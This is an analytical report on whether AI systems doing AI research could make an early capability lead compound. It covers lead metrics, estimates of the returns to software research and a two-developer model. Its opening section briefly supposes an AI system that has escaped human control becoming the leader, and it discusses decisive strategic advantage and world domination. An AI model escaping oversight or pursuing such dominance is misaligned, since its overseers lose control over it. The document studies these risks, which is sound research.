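# Whether increasing returns make an early AI capability lead self-reinforcing

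## Measuring a lead and the terms for judging it

An AI capability lead is the gap between the developer with the most capable AI (the leader) and the one behind it (the follower). Either could be a company, a state, or an AI system that humans no longer control. Technological leads have usually eroded because rivals copied the leader's products, hired its staff and bought its tools. AI might be different because AI systems can do AI research. A developer with better AI would have better researchers, so it might improve faster simply because it is ahead.

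If an early AI lead compounds, rivals may never catch up, whereas a lead that fades gives the leader little more than extra time. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes two camps. One expects advanced AI to spread as earlier technologies did, so that rivals eventually converge and only the speed is uncertain. The other thinks a leader could entrench itself permanently. Governments that back the wrong camp will either overreact to a temporary lead or fail to act while a permanent one forms. Whether leads compound also determines whether a later rival could ever catch up with an AI system that had escaped human control.

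AI systems already do some AI research. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. By "leading," Anthropic meant that Claude could finish most of a task from a high-level prompt, with people supervising. The same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined jobs that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both fall short of full automation, in which AI systems do all the work of AI research.

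### Ratio, lag and catch-up time

This report measures a lead in terms of the software level, A, which is how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. Better algorithms, data and training raise A. The capability ratio is the leader's software level divided by the follower's at the same date. The calendar lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped improving.

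These measures can diverge widely. Suppose the leader's software level starts at 1 and reaches 2, 8 and 64 at the end of the next three years, and the follower reaches each level one year later.

| End of year | Leader's A | Follower's A | Capability ratio | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 year |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 year |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 8 | 1 year |

The follower has made no mistakes and is still one year behind, but the ratio between leader and follower has quadrupled because the latest year contained three doublings and the first contained one.

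When growth is steady, the calendar lag equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings in the ratio. A fourfold ratio is two doublings, so if software doubles every six months, the lag is twelve months. If the ratio then rises to eight and the doubling time falls to three months, the lag is only nine months once the faster pace has lasted a while. The lead has doubled when measured as a ratio but shrunk by a quarter when measured in calendar time.

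Catch-up time depends on what the follower can do from now on. In the table, the follower at the end of year 3 needs three more doublings. If it can repeat the leader's pace, that takes a year. If it has fewer chips and manages one doubling a year, it takes three. If it can train its model on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation), it might take much less than a year. Catch-up time is the figure a late rival would most like to know, but nobody can observe it directly because leaders keep advancing.

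A fixed lag can also be worth more at one time than at another. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, imagined a future that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. A three-year lead in that world would match a lead of 30 to 300 years in the original, and Kokotajlo argued that several great powers of the past 300 years could have conquered the whole world as it stood 30 years before them. (The essay also values a six-month lead at 15 to 150 years. At those speeds it should be 5 to 50, which makes the low end a good deal less frightening.)

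### What a tenfold ratio buys

The software level, A, measures efficiency. A developer with ten times the software level can get ten times as much AI work out of the same chips, but is not necessarily ten times as likely to win a war, a market or a game of chess.

Chess is the best-documented case. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) points out that exponential increases in computing power give a chess program only linear gains in search depth. The program's Elo rating, a scale on which a fixed gap in points means a fixed chance of winning, also seems to rise only linearly, so each tenfold increase in computing power adds roughly the same number of points. Something similar has held for language models. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that a thousandfold rise in effective compute (computing power adjusted for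 better software) has recently produced one jump the size of that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which makes a tenfold difference in effective compute worth a third of such a jump.

Contests can magnify a difference in capability as well as reduce it. Kokotajlo's examples are mostly naval. By 1860, for instance, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete, in the sense that one new ship could have beaten the old ships combined. Predicting dominance from a capability ratio therefore also requires an argument about whether the particular contest magnifies or reduces the difference.

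What goes into A is also somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data, and that much of the measured gain might come from a few changes that help more in larger training runs. If so, a follower that knew every technique but had fewer chips could not reach part of the leader's software level, and comparisons at a "fixed stock of chips" would depend on the size of that stock.

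### Two meanings of "increasing returns"

Economists have used the phrase "increasing returns" about markets for decades. *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* (Arthur 1996) explains that the older view of markets rests on diminishing returns, under which companies that get ahead eventually run into limits. In Norway, for example, the good hydroelectric sites run out, further hydro power costs more, and oil keeps a share of the market (Santa Fe Institute, *W. Brian Arthur*). Under increasing returns, a lead tends to grow. A network with more users is more useful, so it attracts more users, which is how Facebook displaced Myspace. Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that such a market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start". Arthur's contribution was to treat the outcome as a process that small chance events can steer, so the winner need not have the best product.

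In the other sense, increasing returns occur in research, when progress today speeds up later progress. This can happen in a laboratory that sells nothing, and a market can tip towards one firm while its technology does not improve. A leader might therefore have both kinds of increasing returns or only one. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, although popular discussion of AI races often conflates them.

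The research meaning is based on what Davidson and colleagues call the software feedback loop. AI systems find better algorithms, data and training techniques, developers use these to build better AI systems, and those systems do the next round of research. The main delay is training a new leading model, which they estimate takes about three months. They also describe slower loops in which AI designs better chips or builds more of them. If the software loop makes progress accelerate with a fixed stock of chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

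Each round of a feedback loop in AI research makes the researchers better, but it also uses up some of the easier discoveries. Progress accelerates only if the improvement in the researchers outweighs the added difficulty of the discoveries that remain.

### The law of motion

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets this race out with an equation that it credits to the economist Charles Jones (1995):

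$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, E^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

The left side is the speed at which the software level rises. E is research effort, whether from people or machines, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra parallel effort speeds up progress. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the speed. If it were 0.5, doubling the speed would take four times as many researchers, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, θE^λ A^(−β), which falls as A rises if β is positive and effort stays constant.

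The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, measures the returns to software research. If research effort E grows at a steady rate, the software level A can also grow steadily only if the extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty, which happens when A grows r times as fast as E. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore doubles the software level r times.

Full automation closes the loop. Research effort is then the stock of chips, c, multiplied by the amount of AI work each chip can do, so E = cA. Putting this into the equation gives a proportional growth rate of

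$$\theta\, c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

and everything turns on the sign of λ − β. If λ is larger, r is above 1 and every improvement raises the growth rate. If β is larger, r is below 1 and every improvement lowers it.

Suppose, for illustration, that λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so r = 1.2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. Because the doubling times keep shrinking by this ratio, infinitely many doublings would fit into about fifteen times the length of the first. No real software does this, so something outside the equation has to stop the process. If β is 0.75 instead, r = 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11% longer than the one before, so progress continues at an ever slower rate. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so they don't settle which case applies.

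Epoch AI warns that the automated version counts only cognitive labour. If research also needs experiments that use a lot of computing power, and better software doesn't much reduce the computing power they need, the equation overstates the case for acceleration. Also, r compares a single developer's pace with its own past pace, so an r above 1 is not enough to determine whether the distance between two developers will grow, or by which measure.

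### Where the question came from

The mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good was comparing machines with people, and the argument did not settle how the second such machine would fare against the first.

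Good had written that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky thought this certainty needed some questioning, and asked how large the returns are when an AI reinvests its cognitive work in improving itself. The paper uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, to show that the speed of the return matters as well as its size. Each neutron released led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If that average had been below 1, the reaction would have died away. At the same average but without delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

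Yudkowsky also raised a problem for the view that leads compound. If knowledge helps produce more knowledge, the most advanced country should keep pulling further ahead of the rest, but it doesn't. His explanation is that knowledge crosses borders, so a country that is behind can easily import it. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because human genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool. AI projects could resemble either case. Yudkowsky suggested that a seven-day lead could become impossible to close if there were enough secrecy and capability rose steeply enough in the final stage. He leaned towards that outcome, mainly because he expected very high returns, but he granted that the faster progress of chess programs after they went open-source was evidence against it.

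Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom argued that a faster takeoff widens the gap between projects. Leading projects in the past were often a few months to a few years ahead, and if progress accelerates sharply, a rival that starts its takeoff shortly after the leader may still be far less capable when the leader finishes.

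The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the same post that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with an advantage still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the world. In a later essay, Kokotajlo disputes that the leader must outpace everyone else combined. If every project can use public discoveries but keeps its own private, the leader needs only to out-innovate each rival separately, and its stock of secrets grows faster than the runner-up's. I think this argument is sound as far as it goes, but the result depends on how the lead is measured. If each discovery multiplies efficiency, the capability ratio widens, whereas if discoveries add up at constant rates, the lag grows but the ratio levels off. The argument also requires the leader to keep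 its discoveries secret, which Britain failed to do with its industrial machinery.

These disputes are easier to settle in steps, and the order matters. The first step is to measure the lead, stating which measure is in use. The second is to estimate r, which determines whether a developer's own progress speeds up or slows down. The third is to calculate what a given r does to the ratio and the lag between two developers on the same law of motion when nothing else interferes. The fourth is to account for other influences. Experiments need chips, discoveries leak, customers may concentrate on the leader or spread across developers, and revenue pays for more chips. These influences matter even if r is low, since Sytsma finds that deployment and reinvestment can entrench a leader even without an intelligence explosion. The last step is to compare the result with the gaps between real developers.

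## Estimating the returns to AI software research

Whether a developer's own progress speeds up after full automation depends on r, the number of times its software level doubles when its cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Researchers have estimated r for chess engines, image recognition and language models, among other fields. Most of the central estimates lie between 0.8 and 2, and most of the uncertainty ranges include 1.

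### Why the threshold is 1

Once research is fully automated, if the stock of chips is fixed, only better software can add research effort. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a toy model. It starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third needs 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles.

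If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling needs three papers and takes a month and a half, and the third takes just over a month. Every doubling takes 75% as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into eight months. The value of r is about 0.63 in the fizzle and about 1.7 in this explosion. If the work doubled each time, r would be 1 and every doubling would take two months.

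An r below 1 can still produce a year of very fast progress. In Forethought's example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves about 30-fold in ten months before progress becomes slow. If r were 3 instead, each doubling would take 63% as long as the last, and the fifth would take less than five days.

All of this assumes that research effort rises in proportion to the software level. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider two ways this could happen. If better software halves the computing power that an AI researcher needs, the developer can run twice as many researchers on the same chips, so research effort rises in exact proportion. If better software instead produces a smarter model from the same training run, the developer has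 better researchers but no more of them. Research effort then rises in proportion only if doubling the software level makes each researcher worth two of the old ones. Chan and colleagues call this assumption potentially questionable, and the existing estimates of r for AI depend on it because they measure training efficiency.

### From growth rates to r

Nobody has to wait for full automation to estimate r. It describes how software responds to research effort, and in principle it doesn't matter whether people or machines supply the effort. When effort and the software level both grow at steady rates, r is the ratio of the two rates:

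$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of software efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}$$

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this the naive method and recommends it only for rough estimates. The paper applies it to the whole US economy. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research inputs by 5.15%, so r was about 0.27.

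*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) provides figures for the same calculation for AI. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, which is 1.24 doublings. The efficiency of AI on a fixed set of tasks has grown about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives an r of 1.07. No one knows either growth rate to within 0.2, and if staff had grown 2.6-fold a year instead, r would be 0.96 and the forecast would switch from an intelligence explosion to progress that fizzles out.

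With a long series of measurements, statisticians can add random noise to the law of motion and find the values of λ and β that fit best. If they have only one average growth rate, they can instead start from a broad range of plausible values and update it on that number. But any method can learn only so much when inputs and outputs rise together. In the US data, a standard dataset for studying whether ideas are getting harder to find, inputs and outputs have a correlation of 0.974. *Estimating Idea Production* calculates that 67 years of such data carry about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. The ratio r is much easier to estimate, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, but even this requires assuming that research raises productivity at all, and the fit could not rule out a λ of zero at the usual level of significance.

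For AI, the difficulty of separating λ from β matters because r only determines whether progress accelerates. How fast it accelerates depends on λ − β.

### The published estimates

The best data on software come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine with a detailed public history. Its developers estimate how many Elo points each improvement adds, and Epoch AI converted those points into the extra computing time that would have given the same gain. To measure research effort, Epoch AI counted the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting estimate of r is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the threshold of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away.

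Epoch AI also studied four fields for which it had only an average rate of efficiency growth. It measured research effort by the number of people publishing relevant work. As Forethought lists them, the central estimates were 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problem called Boolean satisfiability. All four are above 1, but none by a statistically significant margin. Epoch AI gave chess more weight because its data were better, and concluded that the results are consistent with a software intelligence explosion but not strong evidence for one. Hardware had improved about as fast as software over the same decades, so new hardware might have made many of the software discoveries possible.

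Forethought started with these numbers and first adjusted them upwards. Most of them cover only training algorithms. Fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work in several steps) multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New software also lets AI do things that older systems could not do at all. Efficiency figures mostly miss this, so Forethought allowed up to another factor of two. This gave a best guess for r of about 1 to 4.

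Forethought then lowered this to about 0.5 to 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing fast, and a software intelligence explosion would not have that growth. These adjustments are judgments about the size of effects that nobody has measured. They also roughly cancel out, since Epoch AI's unadjusted range for computer vision was 0.8 to 2.4. A companion report, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, simulates progress after full automation with the computing power for experiments held constant. According to Tadepalli's comparison of the literature, the report's central r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

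Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill extended the estimates to language models in 2025. Their central values, which Chan and colleagues use, run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. The table compares the estimates that have an uncertainty range with the estimate for the US economy.

| Field | Central r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
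| Computer vision, 2024 estimate | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 (90%) |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) |

Language models are the most important field here and the only one in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill's interval for reinforcement learning, their remaining subfield, runs from 0.38 to 2.71, which rules out very little.

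Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed it. Averaging the three subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 8.5 doublings, progress would be ten times faster than at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, all 8.5 would take about 17 months.

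This timing depends heavily on λ, which the data barely constrain. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster. That is hard to believe, since researchers working in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work, and Tadepalli's model does not allow λ to exceed 1. With r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and about 44 months if it were 0.5. So the estimate of a year and a half is towards the fast end of what an r of 1.4 implies, even before accounting for any bottlenecks.

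### Tadepalli's two conditions

The estimates so far treat research effort as a single quantity, so they assume that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies, implausibly, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model therefore divides AI research into many tasks and distinguishes two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, with people doing the rest. Efficiency is the amount of research work that AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. The tasks are complements, so a surplus of work on one cannot fully make up for a shortage on another. The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily work on one task can substitute for work on another, and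 Tadepalli's baseline value is 0.61.

Each kind of progress has its own returns:

$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} \qquad\qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}$$

When the underlying level of AI technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. A software intelligence explosion happens only if r_E and r_C are both above 1. In the long run, the smaller of the two determines the pace.

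Suppose first that AI becomes much more efficient but no more capable. AI work becomes almost free on the tasks AI can do, and the tasks it can't do limit research output. With σ at 0.61, a developer whose AI can do half of all research tasks could never get more than about six times the output of its human staff working alone, even with unlimited AI labour. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling would be about 370 times. The ceiling keeps rising only if the share of tasks that need humans keeps shrinking, and that share has to shrink fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

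If capability rises but efficiency doesn't, AI can do more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them. Total research output can't exceed what the human staff and the researchers that the chips can replace would produce together. A company with 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000 can't exceed the equivalent of 2,000 researchers, however versatile its AI becomes. Efficiency gains effectively add automated researchers. Without them, the workforce stays fixed while the problems get harder.

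The efficiency returns, r_E, are the ordinary r applied to the cost of running AI instead of training it. If AI could do every research task, human labor would no longer be a bottleneck and only the efficiency condition would matter. The capability condition therefore determines whether the feedback loop can sustain itself while people still do part of the work.

Tadepalli measures efficiency progress with a weighted average of four sources. He gives half the weight to the fall in the price of running open models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. He splits the other half equally among three studies of training efficiency, two on language models and one on image recognition. The average is the 2.5-fold annual gain used in the worked example, which gives an r_E of 1.07.

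Capability is harder to measure because no one has published a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli works from the time horizon, a measure by the evaluation organisation METR of how long a task can be, in skilled human time, before a model's chance of completing it falls to one half. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The next step is to work out how research hours are spread across tasks of different lengths. In METR's own task collection, the share of working hours in long tasks falls with length in such a way that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The capability returns are then

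$$r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

In this formula, k describes how quickly the share of work falls with task length (1.31), s is the fraction of horizon growth that comes from software rather than more computing power (0.46), g_h is the growth rate of the horizon (1.93 a year, or a doubling every 131 days), and g_R is the growth rate of research effort (0.86 a year). The result is 3.45. Chan and colleagues cite a faster pace since 2024, with the horizon doubling about every three months. Using that pace would raise the capability returns further but would not change the efficiency returns.

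All six inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges.

| | Baseline | Median | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws, and only these end in a software intelligence explosion. In 37%, only capability improves fast enough. In 7%, only efficiency does, and in another 7% neither does. The median for capability is well below the baseline because the ranges for k and σ extend further below their baseline values than above them.

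Tadepalli rightly warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges used in the simulation, and a different reading of the same literature would change it. The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of the draws, and this comparison does not depend on how fast research effort has grown, because that growth rate is the denominator of both returns.

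The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, whereas knowing the other five inputs exactly would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The model only partly solves the problem of the first-year students. Within each task, it still treats quantity as a substitute for quality, so an AI that does a task brilliantly counts the same as one that does it adequately at a lower price. An AI with better judgment than any human about which research to pursue would count only as an efficiency gain. The model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, which some forecasters consider the most important route. It also leaves out the computing power that experiments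 need.

### How the estimates go wrong

Every estimate of r divides by the growth of research effort, which nobody has a good measure of. Counting only the researchers in one field leaves out people elsewhere whose ideas the field uses. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, a technique from computer vision researchers who would not appear in a count of language researchers. A count of all AI researchers, however, consists mostly of people whose work does not improve leading models. Erdil and colleagues point out that the choice of count matters most in young fields, where narrow counts grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base.

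Figures in Tadepalli's appendix give a sense of how much this matters. Research effort grows 2.4-fold a year when measured by staff at the leading companies, which gives an r of 1.07. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, which would give an r above 4 at the same rate of efficiency progress. Including the computing power used for experiments would raise input growth to about 3.2-fold and lower r to 0.8. The leading companies' own staff are probably the most relevant of these groups, but they also read other people's papers, which probably biases the 1.07 estimate somewhat downward.

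Estimates of efficiency progress, the other half of the calculation, are no more certain. The next table shows five of them, each divided by the same growth in company staff. Four are the ones Tadepalli combines, and the fifth, the tenfold figure, is Epoch AI's best guess, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold.

| Evidence on efficiency progress | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| All training of language models, best guess | 10-fold | 2.7 |
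| Price of running open models | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Pretraining of language models | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Language-model improvements that help equally at every scale | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |

The last row comes from a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old and new model designs to see where the efficiency gains came from. They found that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Because this advantage grows with the size of the training run, a developer could adopt the transformer, discover nothing more, buy more chips every year, and still record rapid "software progress". In the study, almost all of the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefit grows with scale. Improvements that did not depend on scale together raised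 efficiency by a factor of only 2.6.

This is probably the most serious objection to the published estimates. After full automation with a fixed stock of chips, training runs would stop growing, and so would any gains that came from scale. Chan and colleagues agree that mixing software progress with growing computing power biases r upwards. Tadepalli gives the 1.09-fold figure a weight of one-sixth, which lowers the central r_E from about 1.26 to 1.07. But the simulations draw efficiency progress from a bell curve (on a logarithmic scale) centred on 2.5-fold a year. The 1.09-fold figure lies almost six standard deviations below that centre, so practically none of the 200,000 draws come close to it. If it were correct, r_E would be about 0.1 and the model would not produce an explosion.

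The study's finding may not hold for leading models, because its experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 computing operations and it extrapolated from them to models at about 10^23. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over a recent year in which training runs hardly grew, which is difficult to explain if scale accounts for most of the improvement.

Better data is the other candidate. AI companies spend billions of dollars on training data, and some of the measured efficiency gain probably comes from cleaner text, material generated by other models, and practice environments for reinforcement learning. The effect on r depends on who can produce the data. If companies have to buy it from human experts, a larger automated workforce won't produce much more of it. If AI systems can build good training environments themselves, data might be one of the easier routes to an explosion.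 The Epoch AI essay concludes that scale and data together make a software intelligence explosion less likely than it had seemed, but don't rule it out.

The assumption that many weak researchers equal one strong one causes errors in both directions. If many mediocre researchers cannot replace an outstanding one, extra copies of the same model are worth less than the standard equation implies, and a smarter model is worth more. Chan and colleagues list the second effect among the reasons r might be higher than the estimates. Which effect is larger depends on whether future progress makes AI cheaper or better, and a single r does not distinguish the two.

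Economists developed the law of motion for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but an automated workforce might grow a hundredfold in months. The equation implies that infinite labour would produce infinite progress instantly, even though some problems have to be solved in sequence and chips have a limited speed. An estimate of r that fits the past decade might therefore be wrong for a workforce of that size.

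### Evidence that would narrow the range

The most useful number would be the rate at which the computing power needed to run leading models at a fixed level of performance falls. Tadepalli's best source estimates it from the prices of a small set of open models between April 2024 and November 2025. AI companies could measure it directly by recording how much computing power each new model needs to complete the same set of research tasks. They would also have to report the computing power used in training, since a company can use more of it there to reduce what a model needs to run, without any software discovery.

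Larger versions of the Gundlach experiments would help settle whether the gains depend on scale. Researchers would train older and newer designs on the same data with much more computing power than the original study had, then change the data while keeping the design fixed. If the transformer's advantage stopped growing at larger scales, the r of 0.1, which leaves out every gain that depends on scale, would look too pessimistic. If it kept growing, most of the values of r above 1 would be hard to defend for a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI also suggests studying how a shortage of computing power affects software progress. A company could give randomly chosen teams different computing budgets and compare the improvements they find, which would separate the contribution of labour from that of chips better than any historical trend can.

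The companies already have other evidence. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. With these figures, the denominator of r would measure actual research effort instead of headcount.

Estimating capability returns requires a list of tasks. Anthropic has sorted its model research and development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only the totals. With the individual ratings, repeated every few months, Tadepalli could measure the shrinking human share directly instead of inferring it from time horizons. Longer test tasks would also help. METR's collection has 31 tasks with an estimated length of eight hours or more, but only five of them have times from people who completed them.

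## Working out what those returns do to the gap between two developers

Since r could be above or below 1, we need to work out what happens to a lead in both cases. Suppose two developers have fully automated their research and share nothing, so neither publishes, loses staff to the other or sells anything the other could copy. Each has a fixed stock of chips and uses all of it for AI research. The constants θ, λ and β are the same for both, and progress doesn't depend on luck.

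No real pair of companies fits this description, but assuming it lets us get exact answers from the law of motion. We can then see which later complications change the outcome and which change only the speed.

### Two developers with the same chips

Under full automation, each developer's software level follows

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, c^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If both developers have the same chips, c, how fast each one improves depends only on the level it has already reached, because the date does not appear on the right-hand side of the equation. A follower that reaches some level in June will therefore improve from there exactly as the leader did after reaching it in March. It repeats the leader's path three months late, so the calendar lag stays at three months whatever r is. The catch-up time also stays at three months, because the follower always needs three months to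 make the progress that the leader made in its last three.

The capability ratio behaves differently. Since the follower is where the leader was three months ago, the ratio is the factor by which the leader's software has improved in the last three months. If r is above 1, the ratio grows because the leader improves by a larger factor every quarter. The ratio stays the same if r is exactly 1, and shrinks towards 1 if r is below 1.

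Subtracting one developer's proportional growth rate from the other's gives the same result:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{A_L}{A_F} = \theta\, c^{\lambda}\left(A_L^{\lambda-\beta} - A_F^{\lambda-\beta}\right)$$

Because the leader's A is larger, the bracket is positive when λ exceeds β and negative when λ is below β. Tadepalli derives a version of this rule in which each extra 1% of cumulative research, after allowing for duplicated work, changes the growth rate by r − 1 percent. In Tadepalli's model, the smaller of the capability and efficiency returns takes the place of r. A leader with 10% more accumulated research than its rival grows about 5% faster if r is 1.5 and about 3% slower if r is 0.7.

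Suppose λ is 1, so that β = 1/r, and the leader starts at A = 1 with software doubling every six months. The starting growth rate, g₀, is then ln 2 divided by half a year, or 1.386 per year. Solving the law of motion for r = 1.5 gives

$$A(t) = \left(1 - \frac{g_0 t}{3}\right)^{-3}$$

and for r = 0.7 it gives

$$A(t) = \left(1 + \frac{3 g_0 t}{7}\right)^{7/3}$$

with t in years. The follower reaches A = 1 at month 3. The table shows the capability ratio from then on, including a column for r = 1.2, the central value in Forethought's simulations.

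| Month | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.43 | 1.45 |
| 6 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 | 1.52 |
| 12 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.54 | 1.79 |
| 18 | 1.21 | 1.41 | 1.66 | 2.61 |
| 24 | 1.18 | 1.41 | 1.84 | 16.1 |

The follower is three months behind in every cell. At month 24 with r = 1.5, the leader's software is about 2,300 times as good as at the start, and the follower's is 143 times as good. If the leader stopped there, the follower would still catch up in three months.

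In the equation, the leader's software level becomes infinite at month 26 and the follower's at month 29. I'll call each of these dates that developer's runaway. Real software has limits, so the equation's results for the last few weeks before a runaway aren't a forecast. If both developers face the same limit, the follower reaches it three months after the leader, and the ratio of their software levels returns to 1.

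The columns barely differ for the first six months. Someone who knew the ratio at month 6 to within 10% could not tell an r of 0.7 from an r of 1.2. By month 24, raising r from 1.2 to 1.5 increases the ratio from less than 2 to 16, although both values of r are well within the range of published estimates. λ also matters, because the speed of acceleration depends on λ − β. Halving λ while keeping r at 1.5 gives exactly the figures in the r = 1.2 column.

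The six-month doubling time describes the starting growth rate. At r = 1.5 the first doubling takes about 5.4 months, because growth speeds up. The difference between the starting rate and the length of the first doubling can noticeably shift the runaway date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a λ − β of 0.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The runaway comes after 16.65 months if 4.5 months describes the starting rate, and after 19 months if it is the measured length of the first doubling.

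### How general the result is

The constant lag doesn't depend on the particular equation. It holds whenever a developer's speed depends only on its own software level. The ratio then widens if the proportional growth rate rises with A, even if no runaway ever comes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives an example:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A \log A$$

Here growth is faster than any exponential, but A is still finite at every date. A follower on this path stays a fixed time behind while the leader's multiple over it keeps growing. Ord expects AI self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and thinks this would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, so an r of 1.5 in that paper is an r of 2 here if λ is 1.)

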